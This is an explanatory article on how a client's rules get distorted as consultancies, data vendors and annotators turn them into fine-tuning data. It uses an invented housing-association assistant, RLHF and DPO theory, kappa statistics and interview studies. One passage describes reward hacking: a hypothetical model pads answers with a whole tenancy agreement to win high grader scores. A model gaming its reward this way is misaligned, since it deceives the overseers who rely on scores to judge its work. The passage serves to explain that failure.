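# Specification Loss When Third Parties Fine-Tune AI Models for Clients

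## How a client's rules become training data, and who does the translating

A developer first trains a large language model, a program that produces text, on a very large body of general writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of material to change how the model behaves in a particular use. A bank, hospital or government department may want a model that follows its own rules, but few have the staff to do the training, so they pay someone else. The paying organisation is the client. The intermediaries are all the parties between the client and the trained model, such as a model developer, a consultancy, a data vendor and the vendor's subcontractors. The specification is what the client wants the model to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

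Somebody has to turn a client's specification into examples, comparisons and scores, usually thousands of them, before training software can use it. Often several people at different firms do this in turn, each working from the document the last one wrote. Along the way, part of what the client meant can be lost or replaced by something an intermediary meant. "Specification loss" is a descriptive label for this, not an established technical term.

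### An invented example

Suppose a housing association (a non-profit landlord that lets homes at below-market rents) wants an assistant for its tenants and for the caseworkers who handle repairs, arrears and complaints. Its three rules are that the assistant should answer tenants briefly, give caseworkers full detail, and never predict how a dispute will end. The association hires a consultancy, which buys training data from a vendor. The vendor recruits annotators to label, rank or write examples, and a model developer supplies the model and the computers.

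The rules fit in one sentence, but the housing officers who agreed on them know much more than it says. To them, "briefly" means short enough to read on a phone but still including any deadline. "Full detail" means including the clause of the tenancy agreement and the repair history. They banned predictions because the association is a party to most of the disputes, and a tenant may abandon a good complaint if her landlord's assistant tells her she will probably lose. They would count "complaints like yours usually fail" as a prediction for the same reason, but nobody put that in the brief.

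### From the brief to the finished model

The client's managers write the brief, sometimes with a consultant's help, and engineers or project managers at the next firm turn it into annotation guidelines, the written instructions for annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these training methods, describes this process for a team that buys data to train its own model. Once the contract is settled, the buyer and vendor agree on instructions, which form an intricate document full of corner cases and priorities. In the housing example, the buyer is the consultancy, so the association may never see the guidelines.

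Annotators read the guidelines and produce labels, very often as preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. Say a tenant writes that damp in her bedroom has gone unrepaired for eight months, and asks whether she will win her complaint. One response calls her case strong in 40 words. The other explains the complaints procedure in 150 words and doesn't predict the outcome. An annotator thinking of brevity picks the first, and one thinking of the ban on predictions picks the second. Either way, the pair records the choice but not the reason for it. Some information about the strength of the preference is usually lost too. Annotators may mark their choice on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to which response was preferred before training.

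Developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, not correct. If both responses about the damp predict the outcome and the annotator picks the shorter one, the association has paid for a training example in which the preferred answer breaks its most important rule.

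Instead of comparing responses, an expert can write a rubric, a checklist of criteria by which a person or another model grades each response. One criterion might be "Contains no statement about the likely outcome". OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a developer documentation page, explains how such grades are used in training. The customer defines a grader. For every prompt, the platform samples several candidate answers, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring answers. It repeats this until the model reliably does well by the "grader's understanding of quality". A client that writes its own grader needs fewer intermediaries, though someone on its staff must still put "briefly" into a form that a program can score.

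After annotators label the data, only programs process it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the kinds of responses annotators chose. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, making chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Published recipes often combine several methods. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Meta's 2024 recipe for Llama 3 ran for six rounds. Each round used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled responses, fine-tuned the language model on those, and then applied DPO. The recipe for Tülu 3, from the same year, used fine-tuning on examples, then DPO, then reinforcement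 learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The data arrives in batches. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000 with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. Calibration is the natural time to catch a misreading of the rules, but the buyer's engineers check the batches, and they can compare the labels only with their own idea of what the client wants. The client checks the work at the end, if it has agreed an acceptance test that the delivered data or model must pass.

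Lambert reports that new teams often avoid the cost of hiring annotators by using feedback from an AI model or an off-the-shelf reward model. The AI model can work from the client's guidelines, but the reward model reflects the preferences of the people who labelled its data, who knew nothing about the housing association.

### How much annotators agree

Buyers and vendors commonly judge labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure, percentage agreement, overstates how reliable the annotators are when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who mostly give the common label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 draft answers to tenants and mark whether each answer predicts the outcome of a dispute.

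| | Second annotator: prediction | Second annotator: no prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: prediction | 10 | 10 |
| First annotator: no prediction | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 answers, an observed agreement of 0.80. Each of them marks "prediction" 20 times in 100. If they had spread those marks at random, both would say "prediction" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would say "no prediction" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance alone yields 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

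κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 80% agreement is rather poor here. If each annotator had marked half of the answers as predictions and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for more than two annotators and for data with gaps.

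Neither statistic involves the client. Suppose the guidelines give "you will win" as their only example of a prediction, so both annotators pass every answer that says "complaints like yours usually fail". They agree completely on those answers, which raises kappa, but the officers would reject every one of those labels.

### Who sells the work

In late 2026 the market has a few overlapping kinds of seller. Some are model developers that train custom models for clients. *Custom model training*, a sales page from the French developer Mistral AI, advertises more than 100 custom models in production in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. In March 2026 the company added Forge, a platform on which organisations train models with their own data. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* (2026) reports that Mistral pitches it as a way to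 build models around a client's internal policies as well as its data, which is close to what the housing association wants. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* calls this business "one of the most consequential and least understood markets in enterprise technology".

OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out fine-tuning that customers run themselves. According to its *Deprecations* timetable, self-serve fine-tuning closed to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The grader-based method described above ran only on o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. Other companies now offer customer-run training. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which the customer supplies the data, training code and rewards, and the developer runs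 the machines. The developer no longer has to interpret the client's rules, but the client needs engineers who can write a training loop.

Doing everything in-house is expensive. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the legal and tax publisher, built its own model from an open one. It had a core team of about 30 scientists and engineers and could draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts on its payroll. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the company's technology chief put the whole two-year effort at roughly $40 million. A housing association has neither the experts nor the money, so it will pay another company to do the work.

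A client may well buy through a consultancy, and the model developers have been rapidly expanding their consulting partnerships and services. OpenAI set up a deployment company in May 2026 that places engineers inside client organisations. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) covers its second acquisition, in July. *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* (赵), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that OpenAI is putting $150 million into a partner network that includes BCG, Bain and Accenture. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that IBM's consulting arm now has its own OpenAI-trained engineers. Anthropic has formed a services firm called Ode with the investors Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives its size as about 160 engineers. Much of this deployment work need not involve training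 a model, but it shows who is likely to be present when a client first explains its rules.

Developers and consultancies rely on data vendors to recruit annotators. Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Turing are among the best known. Mercor has a network of more than five million experts and has so far earned most of its revenue from AI laboratories. In July 2026 The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put its gross revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

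Mercor wants to depend less on foundation-model makers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, describes plans to sell evaluation and training services to AI start-ups and to large companies outside the AI industry. Mercor's fundraising material already lists Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the payments company Ramp as customers. The company forecasts that start-ups and large enterprises will together bring in more revenue than the model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall below a third by 2030. These forecasts are meant for investors, and that share would have to fall a long way from its current 91%.

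Mercor raised $750 million in November. In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that no model inherently knows how a specific company does a task according to its "systems, policies, or quality bar". Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, explains that Mercor builds a custom benchmark for each enterprise customer, measures models against that company's standards, and starts further training from there. The benchmark therefore restates the client's rules once more. If the vendor misunderstands a rule when writing the benchmark, the model will be trained to follow the mistaken version and will be scored as correct for doing so.

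Staff at a laboratory such as OpenAI know what a preference pair does to a model and can argue with a vendor over the wording of a guideline. Most other clients, such as housing associations and banks, cannot, so what is known about vendors' work for laboratories probably understates the difficulty for everyone else.

### What counts as specification loss

Specification loss is the difference that intermediaries introduce between what the client wants and what the training signal rewards. Suppose the client wants the model to answer "briefly", and someone at the vendor finds that too vague to label and writes "under 80 words" instead. Annotators then reject a 95-word answer that gives the deadline for an appeal and choose a 60-word answer that omits it. The trained model learns to leave deadlines out, which the client would never have asked for, even though everyone in the chain followed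 their instructions.

Random label noise looks different in the data. A tired annotator sometimes clicks on the wrong response, which may be the longer or the shorter one. These errors lower kappa, and with enough labels they largely cancel out. The 80-word limit produces a systematic misreading, in which most annotators misunderstand a rule in the same way, so buying more labels from the same guidelines only repeats the error.

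Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to give responses that score highly but lack the quality the score was meant to measure. Suppose the association's own officers wrote the rubric line "gives caseworkers full detail", with no intermediary involved, and the model learned to paste in the whole tenancy agreement because the grader gave long answers high marks. The fault would be in the scoring, and it would show up only through training. Reward hacking can be hard to separate from meaning lost in a handover, since a rubric that has lost half of the client's meaning is easier to exploit. One rough test is whether an officer could have spotted the problem by reading the guidelines and labels before training. She could have spotted the 80-word limit that way, but she would probably have needed to see the model's answers to discover the pasted tenancy agreement.

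A client may not know what it wants. The association's managers might think that "complaints like yours usually fail" is useful information, while its caseworkers think it is a prediction. The guidelines have to take one side, so whoever writes them will decide the matter, quite possibly without noticing. From outside, this looks just like specification loss, but there was no settled specification to lose. To tell the two apart, someone would have to show the same answers to several people at the association before the work goes out and see whether they agree.

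## What theory says can be lost at each step

Even if the housing association has run that check and its officers agree on what they want, some of what they want may not reach the trained model. Theory can predict some of these failures with simple arithmetic. Most of the results below concern the last steps, from labels to finished model. They usually assume unlimited data and perfect training, so a real project with a few thousand labels will probably do somewhat worse.

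### What the training formulas assume

RLHF and DPO both normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. It supposes that every response has a score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are two responses to it, r(x, y) is the score (or reward) of response y, and P is the probability that an annotator picks y⁺. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. A score gap, or margin, of 0 gives 50%, and a margin of 2.20 gives 90%. An observed share p of picks for y⁺ corresponds to a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)).

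To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They minimise

L(r) = −E[ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where E is the average over all the pairs, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. RLHF then adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This time E is the average over prompts and the model's own responses. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the penalty for moving.

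Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, set out the known solution. For any two responses it comes to

π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) = π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) × e^(margin / β)

so training multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends on the margin and on β. DPO uses this relation backwards. It expresses the margin through the model's own probabilities and puts that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer minimises

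L(π) = −E[ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β ln(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

These formulas do not include the client. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, Lambert explains that the single number r combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the screen layout. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that the recorded choice is the same whether it came from conviction, whim or misunderstanding.

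### What a later step can put back

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, applies to chains in which each person works only from what the previous person passed on. Nobody in such a chain can know more about the original than the people before them did. Suppose the association's guidelines leave out the officers' view that "complaints like yours usually fail" is a prediction. Annotators who know the rule only from the guidelines cannot label by that view, so the reward model cannot learn it from their labels, even with more computing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies the inequality to the training stage. A reward model can lose information from the preference data but cannot add any, and sampling more responses from the language model adds none either.

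The inequality stops applying once someone goes back to the client or brings in outside knowledge. An annotator who used to work in a housing office may guess why the association bans predictions. The language model was also trained on a lot of text about landlords and tenants before anyone fine-tuned it. But outside knowledge may not fit this client, since the annotator's old employer may have allowed predictions. Contracts have similar gaps because nobody can write down every case in advance.

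Losing information does not always make the finished model worse. Swamy and colleagues examined why RLHF often beats direct methods in practice despite its extra step, and found most support for the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than producing a good one. When it is, the reward model is easy to learn, and later training only has to search among models that score well under a simple reward model. A consultant who turns a muddled brief into a clear one might help in a similar way, though these theorems do not cover that case.

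Keeping the information doesn't guarantee a good model either. If annotators reversed every label, the data would still contain the same information, but the model would learn the opposite of the rule. Anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it, but to discover it, someone has to compare the labels with what the client wants.

### Three cases from the housing association

These cases assume plenty of labels and a starting model that is equally likely to give either response.

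**Hidden context.** The vendor collects pairs of short and detailed answers, with a tenant asking in 70% of them and a caseworker in 30%. The annotators can see who is asking, so they correctly choose the short answer for every tenant and the detailed one for every caseworker. But the file the vendor sends to the developer has no column for user type. The short answer wins in 70% of the pairs, so the learned margin is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 in favour of brevity, whoever is asking.

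The result depends on β. At β = 1, the model gives everybody the short answer 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds of a short answer are about 4,800 to 1, and practically every caseworker gets the wrong style. The wording of some prompts will show who is asking, and the model may learn from that, but "Has anyone looked at the damp in flat 12?" could come from either type of user. Fixing this takes little work. The vendor adds the column, and the developer puts the type of user into the prompt.

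**Random noise.** In 90% of cases, the officers would choose an answer that explains the complaints procedure over one that predicts the outcome. The annotators understand this, but they are tired and record the wrong choice 20% of the time. The recorded share is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The margin is still positive, so the model learns the right preference, but more weakly. The annotators would have to get more than half of the labels wrong to reverse it. Experiments are needed to show how much noise real training tolerates. Two annotators labelling the same pair agree with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or 62%.

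**Systematic misreading.** This time the annotators are careful, but their guidelines' only example of a prediction is "you will win". One response includes "complaints like yours usually fail" and is 40 words long. The other takes 150 words to explain the procedure. Nine in ten annotators think neither response makes a prediction, so they choose the shorter one. The longer response, which the officers want, gets 10% of the labels and a margin of ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. Two annotators agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

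| | Labels for the answer the officers favour | Agreement between two annotators | Learned margin for that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context | 100% | 100% | +0.85 for tenants, −0.85 for caseworkers |
| Random noise | 74% | 62% | +1.05 |
| Systematic misreading | 10% | 82% | −2.20 |

Correcting for chance with kappa doesn't help. If each response appears on the left of the screen half of the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.23 for the noisy batch and 0.64 for the misread one. A buyer who relies on kappa would send back the noisy batch, from which a model would learn the right rule, and pay for the misread batch, from which it would learn the opposite rule.

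So agreement between annotators doesn't measure how well the labels match what the client wants. To measure that, the officers would have to label some of the pairs themselves. If they labelled 50 such pairs from the misread batch and chose the procedure every time, they would match a typical annotator on about five.

### When the data leave out who was asking

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input, including the annotator's identity, aim and mistakes. Its main theorem shows that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other possible responses, so it does not reflect how much each person has at stake.

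Their example is an assistant that advises US school pupils on college admissions. Most of the customers who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

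Suppose a short answer is worth 1 to a tenant and a detailed one 0, while a detailed answer is worth 5 to a caseworker and a short one 0. With 70% tenants and 30% caseworkers, the short answer is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average and the detailed one 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so if the association has to pick one style for everybody, it should pick detailed answers. If detail were worth only 1 to a caseworker, the association should pick short answers. The annotators would produce the same labels in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value of a response.

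They also have a more reassuring theorem about noise. If errors in judging value are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Tired annotators who skim only the long answers would violate the same-distribution assumption, because their errors would all be on long answers.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that learns a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects the labels. They tested the model on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but they left out which criterion applied to each pair. The share of variation in scores explained by the visible text (r²) was 0.89 for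 the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

They then scored responses by the low end of the spread. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. The better of their two versions cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

This would help show that the association was missing a column, although someone would still have to work out which one. It would probably do little about the systematic misreading, where nine in ten annotators agree and the spread is narrow.

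Later work explains why a bigger model does not solve the problem. If the example also includes a medium-length answer, and tenants prefer shorter answers while caseworkers prefer longer ones, the shorter of any two answers wins 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the gaps between scores must add up. The gaps from short to medium and from medium to detailed are each 0.847, so the gap from short to detailed must be 1.69, which means the short answer should beat the detailed one 84% of the time. It wins only 70%, so no set of scores can fit all three win rates.

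Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how badly preferences break this rule across triangles of responses. They prove that extra model capacity removes other errors but leaves this one. More data from the same unmarked file would not remove it either, so the association would not fix this error by buying a larger model or another batch of labels from the developer. Wills and colleagues also cite Gölz and colleagues (2026), who quantify what is lost when one model has to serve groups with different preferences.

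Other researchers treat the groups separately. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a 2024 method from Ramesh and colleagues that prioritizes whichever group the model currently serves worst. This method could protect the caseworkers, but only if the vendor has recorded which pairs are theirs.

### Whether DPO suffers more than RLHF

When a client's rules are hard to pin down, the choice of training method may offer some protection, according to a theorem in Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*. Let γ be the largest difference between people's actual preference probabilities and the closest ones that the Bradley-Terry model allows. According to the theorem, DPO's shortfall from the best possible model is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². If γ is 0.1, these bounds are 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for RLHF, ignoring constants.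 Guo considers 0.06 to 0.14 a realistic range for γ, based on published figures on annotator disagreement.

The theorem assumes that the reward model is large enough for some setting of it to come very close to the true reward, but training won't necessarily find that setting. RLHF normally fits its reward model to the same labels as DPO, with the same kind of loss. Wills and colleagues restate the standard proof that a model with unlimited flexibility minimizes that loss by reproducing the observed preferences, including any distortion in them. In the misreading case, a larger reward model would just learn the margin of −2.20 more accurately.

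Guo's simulations favour RLHF when there is misspecification. Without it, the two methods had almost the same reward, 0.942 for RLHF with the largest reward model and 0.944 for DPO. At γ = 0.1 the rewards were 0.886 for RLHF and 0.824 for DPO, and at γ = 0.2 they were 0.841 and 0.734. However, RLHF's shortfall from its reward without misspecification did not grow with γ², as we would expect from the theorem. Doubling γ would then have roughly quadrupled the shortfall, but it rose from 0.056 to 0.101, which is less than double.

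Independent papers give only partial support, and none tests the claim itself. They take Bradley-Terry as correct, at least for their main results, and study other weaknesses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on which model is too limited. If the language model cannot represent the best behaviour but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO has the advantage. If the two models have matching limits, the methods perform equally well, and Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence. Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, fitted these predictions. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, Shi and colleagues also found that a separate reward model learned more from a small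 number of labels, which may matter more to a housing association than the rest of the theory.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even when the labels follow the true preferences exactly. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the language model is too simple to represent all three values. If the dataset mostly compares the responses with rewards of 2 and 1, DPO makes the response with reward 2 more likely than the one with reward 3, and the average reward falls below its level before training. So a vendor can change what the model learns just by choosing which pairs annotators compare.

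Yang and colleagues look at the reference model, which is the model that training starts from. Suppose the association's starting model gives the forbidden prediction 100 times as often as it explains the procedure. When β = 1, a clean 90% preference for the procedure multiplies the procedure's odds by 9, so the model still gives the prediction about 11 times as often. DPO's loss can fall throughout because it rewards improvement over the starting model, so a developer watching the loss would think training was going well. But RLHF's best solution has the same odds here, so this is hardly a reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

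RLHF may well be the safer choice when labels are scarce or the language model is small. But there is no good evidence that it protects a client from misread guidelines, and little reason to expect it to, because both methods learn from the same preference pairs.

### Whose judgement the annotators supply

On some questions, the officers' view shouldn't count as the right answer, as it has so far. Coyne separates three roles that annotators can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the evidence role, they help establish a fact or a community's view, either of which is independent of the designers. In the authority role, their decision counts because of who they are, much as a jury's does. Coyne argues that annotators in this role must be a random or representative group, and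 that the designers must have agreed to be bound by their decision.

A single project can need all of these. For the housing association, a sensible division would be:

| Judgement | Role | Who should label | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this brief enough? Does it predict the outcome? | Extension | Annotators trained on the officers' decisions | Match with the officers' own labels |
| Is the appeal deadline correct? | Evidence about a fact | Housing lawyers | Match with the rules that set the deadline |
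| Would tenants find this condescending? | Evidence about tenants' views | A representative sample of tenants | Make-up of the sample |
| How hard should the assistant push tenants towards outside help against their landlord? | Authority, if the association will accept it | A randomly chosen panel of tenants | How the panel was chosen |

Most of a client's rules belong in the first row. Coyne supports the extension role because a company has a legitimate interest in how its model talks to people, and because responsibility stays with someone identifiable. Both reasons apply to the association, whose name is on every answer.

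Coyne writes about developers that train their own models, but the extension role changes when an intermediary trains the model. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it tended to turn away annotators who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time. The people who checked the annotators also set the rules. If a consultancy checks annotators against its own judgement when working for the housing association, they will extend that judgement, so the reference labels have to come from the officers. Coyne also accepts inter-annotator agreement as a suitable check for the extension role, but the misreading case shows why a client should not rely on it.

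An appeal deadline is different, because a wrong date stays wrong even if the association approves it. Annotators who know the law should be able to overrule the officers on deadlines. Tenants' views on tone need a third approach. If 30% of tenants find a phrase condescending, that split is the result to record, and a majority vote would hide it, so high agreement would be a poor goal for this group.

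The authority role will be the hardest to get accepted. The association is a party to most of the disputes, so its tenants have a fair claim to a say in how its assistant discusses them. But Coyne argues convincingly that authority and extension cannot be combined. If managers remove panel members who disagree with them, the panel has no authority. Many landlords won't accept this limit, and they would do better to make the decision themselves and say so. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which an organisation credits annotators with decisions that it controlled.

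Coyne acknowledges that when the work is split up like this, somebody must still decide what happens when the judgements conflict. For example, a lawyer may insist on a deadline and two exceptions, which make the answer too long for a phone. In a client's project, the officers should settle that conflict, and the guidelines should include their decision. Otherwise each annotator will settle it pair by pair, some following the lawyer and others the word count, and the priority each one applied will be more hidden context.

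## Interviews with clients, vendors and engineers on how requirements are handed over

A decision by the housing officers is only useful if it reaches whoever writes the guidelines. Researchers have studied this step by interviewing the people involved, but mostly in fields other than language models. A limited search of research preprints found no interviews from 2025 or 2026 with consultants or forward-deployed engineers (engineers a developer places inside a client organisation) who fine-tune language models for clients. The trade press may contain some. The nearest study is *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in sectors such as healthcare, legal services and education. These practitioners write prompts for existing models and build the models into products, so their accounts contain little about how rules become training data.

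One likely reason for the gap, according to Lambert, is that commercial RLHF work is closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a model behaves as the specification given to its annotators required. The rest of this section therefore draws on related work on car loans, self-driving cars, content moderation and academic research.

### Turning a goal into something measurable

The meaning of a requirement can change before anyone writes a guideline. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe such a case in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked for six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of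 these leads. The goal then changed in four steps.

1. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the purchase.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers shared their past decisions.
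3. CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team tried to predict scores for the rest.
4. The scores came in ranges that overlapped from one supplier to the next. Business analysts believed, from market research and word of mouth, that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. A good lead became a person with a score above 500.

The models did little better than chance on people near the threshold, and the company halted the project. Had it worked, the last step, from matching to a threshold, would have mattered a great deal to people with low scores. CarCorp would not have sent the details of someone with a score of 480 to any dealer, even though the matching plan could have connected that person with a dealer who lent to people with such scores.

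The business analysts took part throughout and proposed the threshold themselves, so the change from the earlier versions was not a misunderstanding. They proposed it mostly because the data for those versions did not exist. When the project failed, one of them blamed the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart and no longer talked about how to define a good lead. This is one project, which Passi and Barocas chose because it showed the process clearly. The client and the data scientists belonged to the same corporate group, and a client that buys from an outside firm would probably see fewer of the steps.

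*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) draws on a much wider sample: 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, mostly outside the largest technology companies, interviewed for 30 to 60 minutes each. Model builders often received some data and a request to predict something accurately, and had to guess what the product was for. The requirements they got seldom went beyond accuracy and data security, and only two interviewees from model-building teams had received any requirement about fairness. This is discouraging for a housing association, because its rules concern length, detail and forbidden statements, and these teams rarely received anything of that kind in writing. But Nahar and colleagues interviewed no clients, so the complaint about vague goals comes from the builders, and some clients may believe they explained themselves well.

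### What goes missing between firms

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of hand-overs between firms, though it covers images and sensor data for driver assistance and self-driving cars, not language models. It draws on 19 recorded interviews, totalling more than 50 hours, with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutions in Europe and the UK. The companies ranged from a car maker to its suppliers' suppliers, including a data annotation firm.

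Two researchers coded the transcripts independently. They report a kappa of 0.8 and equate it with 80% agreement, which is a different measure. The team then dropped every problem that came up three times or fewer, which left 18 error types. This filter favours common problems over rare but serious ones, although the paper discusses some of the rare ones separately. Four practitioners reviewed the list, and the one from a car maker compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers keep. Many of the 18 types concern cameras and sensors, but four directly concern how a client's instructions are passed on.

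One interviewee said that car makers define requirements but may not share them directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach annotators. This is the study's clearest statement of specification loss, but it comes from a university researcher, so it is probably second-hand. A machine learning expert at the car maker said that even a team that annotates its own data may explain the details in meetings, write nothing down and soon forget them. Bringing the work in-house would not prevent this loss by itself.

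One of Nahar and colleagues' interviewees gave more direct evidence that the choice of intermediary matters. When several labelling companies received the same specification and parts of it were unclear, they disagreed widely on the labels, evidently because each had filled the gaps in its own way. The interviewee gave no figures.

A machine learning expert at a supplier of safety software said that annotators often don't understand why they are labelling something, and that they tell the engineers they would do better "if we knew what this was supposed to train for". An annotator who knew why the housing association bans predictions would be more likely to recognise that "complaints like yours usually fail" is a prediction.

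Clients sometimes withhold the purpose deliberately. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes an outsourcing company in Argentina whose workers had to photograph their own identity documents to train a model that detects forgeries. The workers were uneasy, and managers had to reassure them without revealing much about the client's idea because the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Explaining the purpose does not always work either. An interviewee in Nahar and colleagues' study said that even after an explanation, data collectors "can't always catch it".

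Saeeda and colleagues heard about ambiguous instructions more than any other cause of inconsistent labels. Guidelines referred to "relevant" pedestrians, for example, without defining which ones were relevant. An expert at the annotation company said that clients often supply guidelines but that the company frequently revises them "to improve efficiency", since annotators should not have to read 140 pages. The paper does not report whether the clients approved the shorter versions. An annotation company is badly placed to know which paragraphs matter to the client, though some of the 140 pages were no doubt unnecessary.

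Miceli and Posada examined 210 instruction documents, which they gathered between 2019 and 2021 from the Argentine company and three online platforms with workers in Venezuela. They also observed the work and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. Clients left much of what they meant out of the documents because it seemed obvious to them. For example, "foreign language" meant any language except English, and the examples of a "mail truck" all belonged to the US Postal Service. A worker who labelled hateful posts said that the client's examples were simple, while the real posts depended on context, and that the client marked his work as wrong when it read a post differently.

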